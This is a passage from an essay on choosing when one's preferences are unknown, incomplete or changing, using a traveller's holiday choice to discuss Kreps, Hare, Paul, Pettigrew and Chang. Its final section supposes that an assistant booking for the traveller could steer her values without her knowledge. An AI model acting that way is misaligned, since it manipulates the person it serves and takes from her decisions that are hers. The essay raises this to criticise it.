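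Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealised selves as advisers whom they may follow or ignore. A friend of his was distressed to think that the friend's own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can reject that self. If the friend would become a villain under conditions he had thought ideal, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to choose how to respond to it.

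Carlsmith leaves open that some people, perhaps everyone, may already have values settled enough for every sensible procedure to give the same answer. They could learn what they value by working out that answer. Anyone less settled has to decide part of what they value, and can't wait until they have all the facts, because the decisions include which books to read and which feelings to trust. Even if the traveller knows how each reading order would change her, she still has to choose one.

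## How to decide when the answer is unknown or missing

The traveller has to book a holiday even if she never finds out which one she wants. She is still choosing between a week in New York with her brother, which scores 3 for company and 1 for quiet, and a week alone on the coast near San Francisco, which scores 1 for company and 3 for quiet. How she should decide depends on why she can't say which she prefers.

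### Paying to find out

Suppose the traveller cares only about company or only about quiet, doesn't know which, and thinks the two equally likely. Booking New York now gives her 3 if she turns out to want company and 1 if she turns out to want quiet, an average of 2. Booking the coast now also gives her an average of 2. If she waits until she knows what she wants, she can take the trip that suits her and get 3. Waiting is therefore worth up to 1 to her, and she should accept a higher fare if it reduces the trip's value to her by less than that.

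She will usually gain less than 1 by waiting, and she will gain nothing if she learns nothing. If a month's thought would give her the right answer only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, which is 0.6 more than booking now. If she is already 90% sure that she wants company, booking New York now is worth 2.8, and even certainty would add only 0.2.

The economist Tjalling Koopmans (1962) discussed this wish to keep one's options open in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, by David Kreps (1979), gives its implications. Kreps considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. An airline ticket valid for either city is such a set. Someone who knew she wanted New York would value that ticket as much as a ticket to New York. Kreps allows a person to value it more than a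 ticket to either city alone.

He assumes that extra options never make a set worse. He also assumes that if adding some options to a set is worth nothing to her, adding them to a larger set is worth nothing either. He proved that a person who meets these conditions acts as if she were unsure of her future tastes and valued each set by what she would pick from it under each of them:

value of a set = sum, over her possible tastes, of (probability of that taste × value of the best option in the set according to it).

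A traveller who pays extra for a flexible ticket shows that she doesn't expect to stay as undecided as she is now, but she may not already have a hidden preference. She might pay just as much if she expected her tastes to change or expected to form a preference later.

Sometimes people want fewer options. Joe might choose a cafeteria that serves only fruit over one that also serves cake, because he expects to give in to the cake. This choice breaks Kreps's rule that extra options do no harm. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends Kreps's model to people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves. It also uses a richer range of choices than Kreps did to show that a person's choices between sets of options identify an essentially unique collection of possible future preferences.

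### The missing common scale

These calculations assume that a score of 3 for company matters as much as a score of 3 for quiet, but nothing in the two utility functions justifies this. Multiplying every quiet score by 3 doesn't change how the quiet function ranks trips or gambles between trips. The new scores therefore describe a lover of quiet just as well as the old ones did, but using them in the calculations changes which trip the traveller should book.

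| Trip | Company | Quiet | Average | Quiet × 3 | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coast | 1 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 5 |

The tie has become a clear win for the coast. If she had tripled the company scores instead, New York would have won by the same margin.

Boutilier (2003) considers a program that must decide for a user whose utility function it doesn't know. The program can average over the possible functions, but its decisions then depend on the scale it uses for each one. Philosophers have the same difficulty with moral uncertainty. *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) describes a lottery winner who is 40% confident in a view that scores a donation to a malaria charity at 1,000 and a gift to her family at 10. She is 60% confident in a view that scores them at 40 and 60. Weighted by her confidence, the charity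 averages 424 and the family 40. But if the second view's scores are multiplied by 34, the family averages 1,228 and the charity 1,216.

One common repair rescales every function so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. When the traveller has only two trips to consider, they tie. Adding a room above a nightclub in a city where she knows nobody breaks the tie. The room scores 1 for company and −5 for quiet before rescaling, which stretches the quiet scale so far that New York rises to 0.75 on it. New York now beats the coast by 0.875 to 0.5, but a room she would never book shouldn't affect her choice between the two trips.

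Her choice of tickets doesn't supply a scale either. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that the standard models can't separate what a person's tastes might be from how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose she values each single ticket at 2 and the flexible ticket at 3. These values fit the original scores with even odds, but they fit equally well if she thinks she is three times as likely to want company as quiet and expects the choice of trip to matter three times as much if she wants quiet.

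The traveller's later choices could distinguish the two. In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Ahn and Sarver show that a person's choices between sets of options, combined with how often she later picks each option, identify both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities, provided she anticipates her later choices correctly. If the traveller held many flexible tickets and used three in four of them for New York, she would have been right to think company more likely. This method could work for weekends away, but nobody can repeat the decision to have a second child often enough to measure such frequencies.

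Makins suggests that the lottery winner ask herself how much she would desire each option if a given moral view were true. The traveller could ask how much the coast would matter to her if she turned out to want quiet, and how much New York would matter if she turned out to want company. This puts both answers on the scale of her present desires. It's the most promising repair because it uses those desires instead of a rule for rescaling numbers. But she is unsure about her present desires, so she may be unable to answer these questions either.

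### Choosing across a gap

If the traveller has a preference gap that she expects to last, waiting won't help her. When she knows what each option involves, a widely accepted rule permits her to take any option that isn't worse than another available one. If the choice is between New York, the coast, and New York with a better hotel, she may take the coast or the better New York trip but not the ordinary one. She can toss a coin to choose between those two, since there is no right answer.

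In *Take the sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare describes a case in which this rule seems to conflict with ordinary reasoning about chances. He places two items at random in two opaque boxes, one in each, and adds a dollar to one box. In a version for the traveller, a travel agent flips a coin to decide which of two sealed envelopes gets the New York booking and which gets the coast booking. He then adds an upgrade voucher to the right-hand envelope and tells her so. The voucher raises either trip's scores for company and quiet by 0.5 each. The table lists the company score first.

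| | If New York is on the right | If the coast is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Right envelope | New York with voucher (3.5, 1.5) | Coast with voucher (1.5, 3.5) |
| Left envelope | Coast (1, 3) | New York (3, 1) |

If only company counts, the right envelope is worth 2.5 on average and the left is worth 2. The figures are the same if only quiet counts, so both functions favour the right envelope. But if she opened the envelopes, she would have no preference between their contents, however the coin had landed. One trip would offer more company and the other more quiet, and the voucher is too small to make her prefer either option.

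Hare gives arguments for and against letting her take the left envelope. The argument for it is that she knows she would have no preference if she could see inside, and it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of herself. The argument against it is that the voucher gives her a reason to take the right envelope, and she knows of no reason to take the left one instead. He also compares this with a case in which a single envelope holds one of the two trips, and she can take it with or without the voucher. She should obviously take the voucher there. In both cases, taking the voucher gives her an even chance of each improved trip, and refusing it gives her an even chance of each plain one.

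Hare offers a decision theory for each answer to the puzzle. He leans towards the one he calls prospectism, which permits an action only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one acceptable way of completing the agent's preferences. Taking the left envelope doesn't have the highest expected utility on any such completion, so prospectism forbids it.

In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield defend taking either envelope. They hold that an action is permissible if, however the world turns out to be, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. They think Hare overlooks a difference between the cases he compares. When there is one envelope, she will prefer what she gets by taking the voucher, whichever trip is inside, but when there are two, she won't, whichever trip comes with the voucher.

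They also argue that it is misleading to count the voucher as a reason by itself. In their example, a person whose house has burned down must choose between two boxes. One holds a gift card for a suit shop and the other a gift card for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss decided which card went in which box. The right box also holds a dollar. If the coin came up heads, the casual clothes card is in the left box, and each box also contains a suit. The person badly wants a suit together with casual clothes, and only the left box can provide both. But the boxes offer the same chance of each card and the same chance of a suit, so a person who counted these goods one at a time would see only the dollar as a reason to prefer either box, and would wrongly choose the right box. The example undermines Hare's argument from reasons but not prospectism, which compares whole outcomes and also favors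 the left box.

Bales and colleagues object to prospectism on other grounds. If a die decides which trip goes in the single envelope, she should still take the voucher. But if a die decides where the trips go in the two-envelope case, and New York goes on the right only on a six, prospectism lets her take either envelope. They conclude that prospectism requires her to take the voucher only when the odds are perfectly balanced. This would be true if her utility functions could differ without limit in how strongly they favoured one trip. The scores above give a less strange result, since she must take the voucher whenever the chance that New York is on the right lies between 37.5% and 62.5%.

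### Why the bonus might be compulsory

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must take the right envelope. (Gustafsson doubts that gaps are rational, but he and Francis assume here that they are.) They first object to the appeal to a better-informed self. If two envelopes each contain a New York booking, and a coin flip decides which one also gets a voucher, the traveller should be indifferent between them now, even though she knows she won't be once she sees inside. So she can't adopt every attitude she knows her informed self will have. Anyone who wants her to adopt that self's lack of preference needs to explain why this attitude is special.

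Francis and Gustafsson then describe a job offer with two pay options. One is $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages only $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and each extra day as much as the last, could sensibly prefer the certain option, even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the other packages if she knew how the coin would land. She cares about salary and holiday, and she can compare her prospects of each without first ranking the packages.

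Their direct argument adds a third option that is clearly worse than the other two. For the traveller, this could be a week in an airport hotel. She draws a ball from a raffle drum containing one red, one white and one blue ball, and its colour decides her trip.

| Raffle | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York | Coast | Airport hotel |
| 2 | Airport hotel | Coast | New York |
| 3 | Coast | Airport hotel | New York |
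| 4 | Coast | New York | Airport hotel |

The only change from each raffle to the next is that the airport hotel swaps places with a better trip. She has no gap between the hotel and either trip, so it shouldn't matter to her which of two equally likely balls brings the hotel. She should therefore be indifferent between raffles 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4, and so between 1 and 4. The blue ball gives the same result in raffles 1 and 4, so she can ignore it. So she shouldn't care which of two equally likely balls brings New York and which brings the coast.

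If so, swapping the plain trips between the two outcomes of the travel agent's coin toss makes no difference to her. After the swap, both envelopes hold the same trip however the coin lands, but only the right one includes the voucher, so the right envelope is better.

The steps depend on the sure-thing principle, which lets a person ignore any outcome that two gambles share. People who give the common answers to Allais's gambles violate that principle, and anyone who thinks those answers are reasonable can reject the argument on that ground. The argument is strong for people who accept the principle. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) reaches the same verdict, but *Hard Choices Made Harder* derives a further result, that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy a handful of individually plausible constraints.

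The traveller can avoid the dispute by taking the right-hand envelope. Everyone agrees that she may take it, and they disagree only about whether leaving it would be a mistake. If she has a hidden preference, she should take it, because it is better on average whether she wants company or quiet. She can see this without a common scale, and she can choose without knowing whether she has a gap or a hidden preference.

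### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes two difficulties in deciding whether to become a parent. The first is that people can't know what parenthood will be like for them until they experience it, just as they can't learn the taste of an unfamiliar fruit from a description. The second is that parenthood may change what they care about, so they may base the decision on preferences they won't have as parents. The first difficulty is smaller for Katherine, who already has a son.

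Paul concludes that such a person can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each life and picking the one she would like better. She can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become in it. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that ordinary decision theory can handle the missing experience. A person can assign probabilities to how good parenthood would be for her, based partly on what parents report. This is a reasonable way to treat ignorance of an experience, but it doesn't deal with a change in values, because parenthood may already have changed the values of the parents giving the reports.

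Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about what she called big decisions, described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become boring, as his friends had as parents. He did have a child, became boring by his old standards, and was happy. His preferences may have been perfectly consistent both before and after he became a father, but Ullmann-Margalit doubted that the usual standards of rational choice can assess the change from one set of preferences to the other. He could have predicted that he would approve of being a father, but that wouldn't have shown that he already wanted to be one.

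Pettigrew proposes that he give weight to what his past, present and future selves value, and choose the life with the highest weighted total. Leave out the past selves and suppose that the man now rates life with a child at 2 and life without one at 5. If he has a child, his later self will rate that life at 9, and if he doesn't, his later self will rate the childless life at 6. Let his present self have weight w and his later self 1 − w. Then

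- life with a child is worth 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w
- life without a child is worth 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w.

The man should have the child if the weight w is below 0.5. Pettigrew's method makes the conflict precise, but the man still has to choose the weight, and his present preferences don't determine it. He also needs a common scale to compare the scores of his different selves. If he halves the scores his later self would give as a father, the childless life scores higher at every weight.

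Agnes Callard thinks that people often acquire values gradually, without a single decision. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to care about music more than she does now. The student only partly understands what makes music worth caring about, and may have to promise herself a treat to stay awake through a symphony. Callard calls this aspiration. An aspirant acts on reasons that she knows are incomplete and expects to understand better later. She is acquiring a new value rather than discovering one she already had, but her choice isn't arbitrary, because each concert gives her more to judge by. However, a recruit to a cult may also feel that he understands more each week. Telling the two cases apart requires a view about what is worth valuing, which neither person's feelings can provide.

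Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be on a par, and that people can sometimes settle such a choice by committing to one of them. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) recounts her best-known example, a person with a preference gap between careers in philosophy and law. In Chang's view, when the person's reasons don't settle which career to choose, she can commit to one and thereby give herself a new reason to pursue it. Tossing a coin would give her no more reason to be a philosopher than she had before.

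Chang limits commitment to cases in which the other reasons don't settle the matter, so people can't justify anything they like by committing to it. For example, nobody can make a clearly bad career the best one this way. It is less clear how firmly a commitment holds if the person who made it can withdraw it whenever she likes. Still, Chang's account fits the traveller who has to choose between her brother and the coast. She can decide to be someone who spends her holidays with her brother, and from then on she has a preference.

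### Choosing for someone else

An assistant, human or artificial, that books for the traveller may estimate a preference she hasn't discovered, but it should ask her or buy a refundable ticket if a mistake would be much worse than a delay. If she has no preference to discover, the assistant can still rule out the airport hotel, but choosing between the other trips without asking would deny her the chance to settle the matter herself. The danger is greatest when the choice will shape her values, because an assistant could steer them, like the machine that chose which book she read first. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that once a person's preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what it means to align a system with them. It proposes that a general-purpose AI assistant instead follow the ideal of a good assistant, with standards negotiated and agreed on by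 the people affected. Such standards could forbid an assistant to reshape someone's values without her knowledge, even if she would be glad of it afterwards. They couldn't settle which trip to book for a traveller who has no preference, but they could require the assistant to tell her that the choice is hers.
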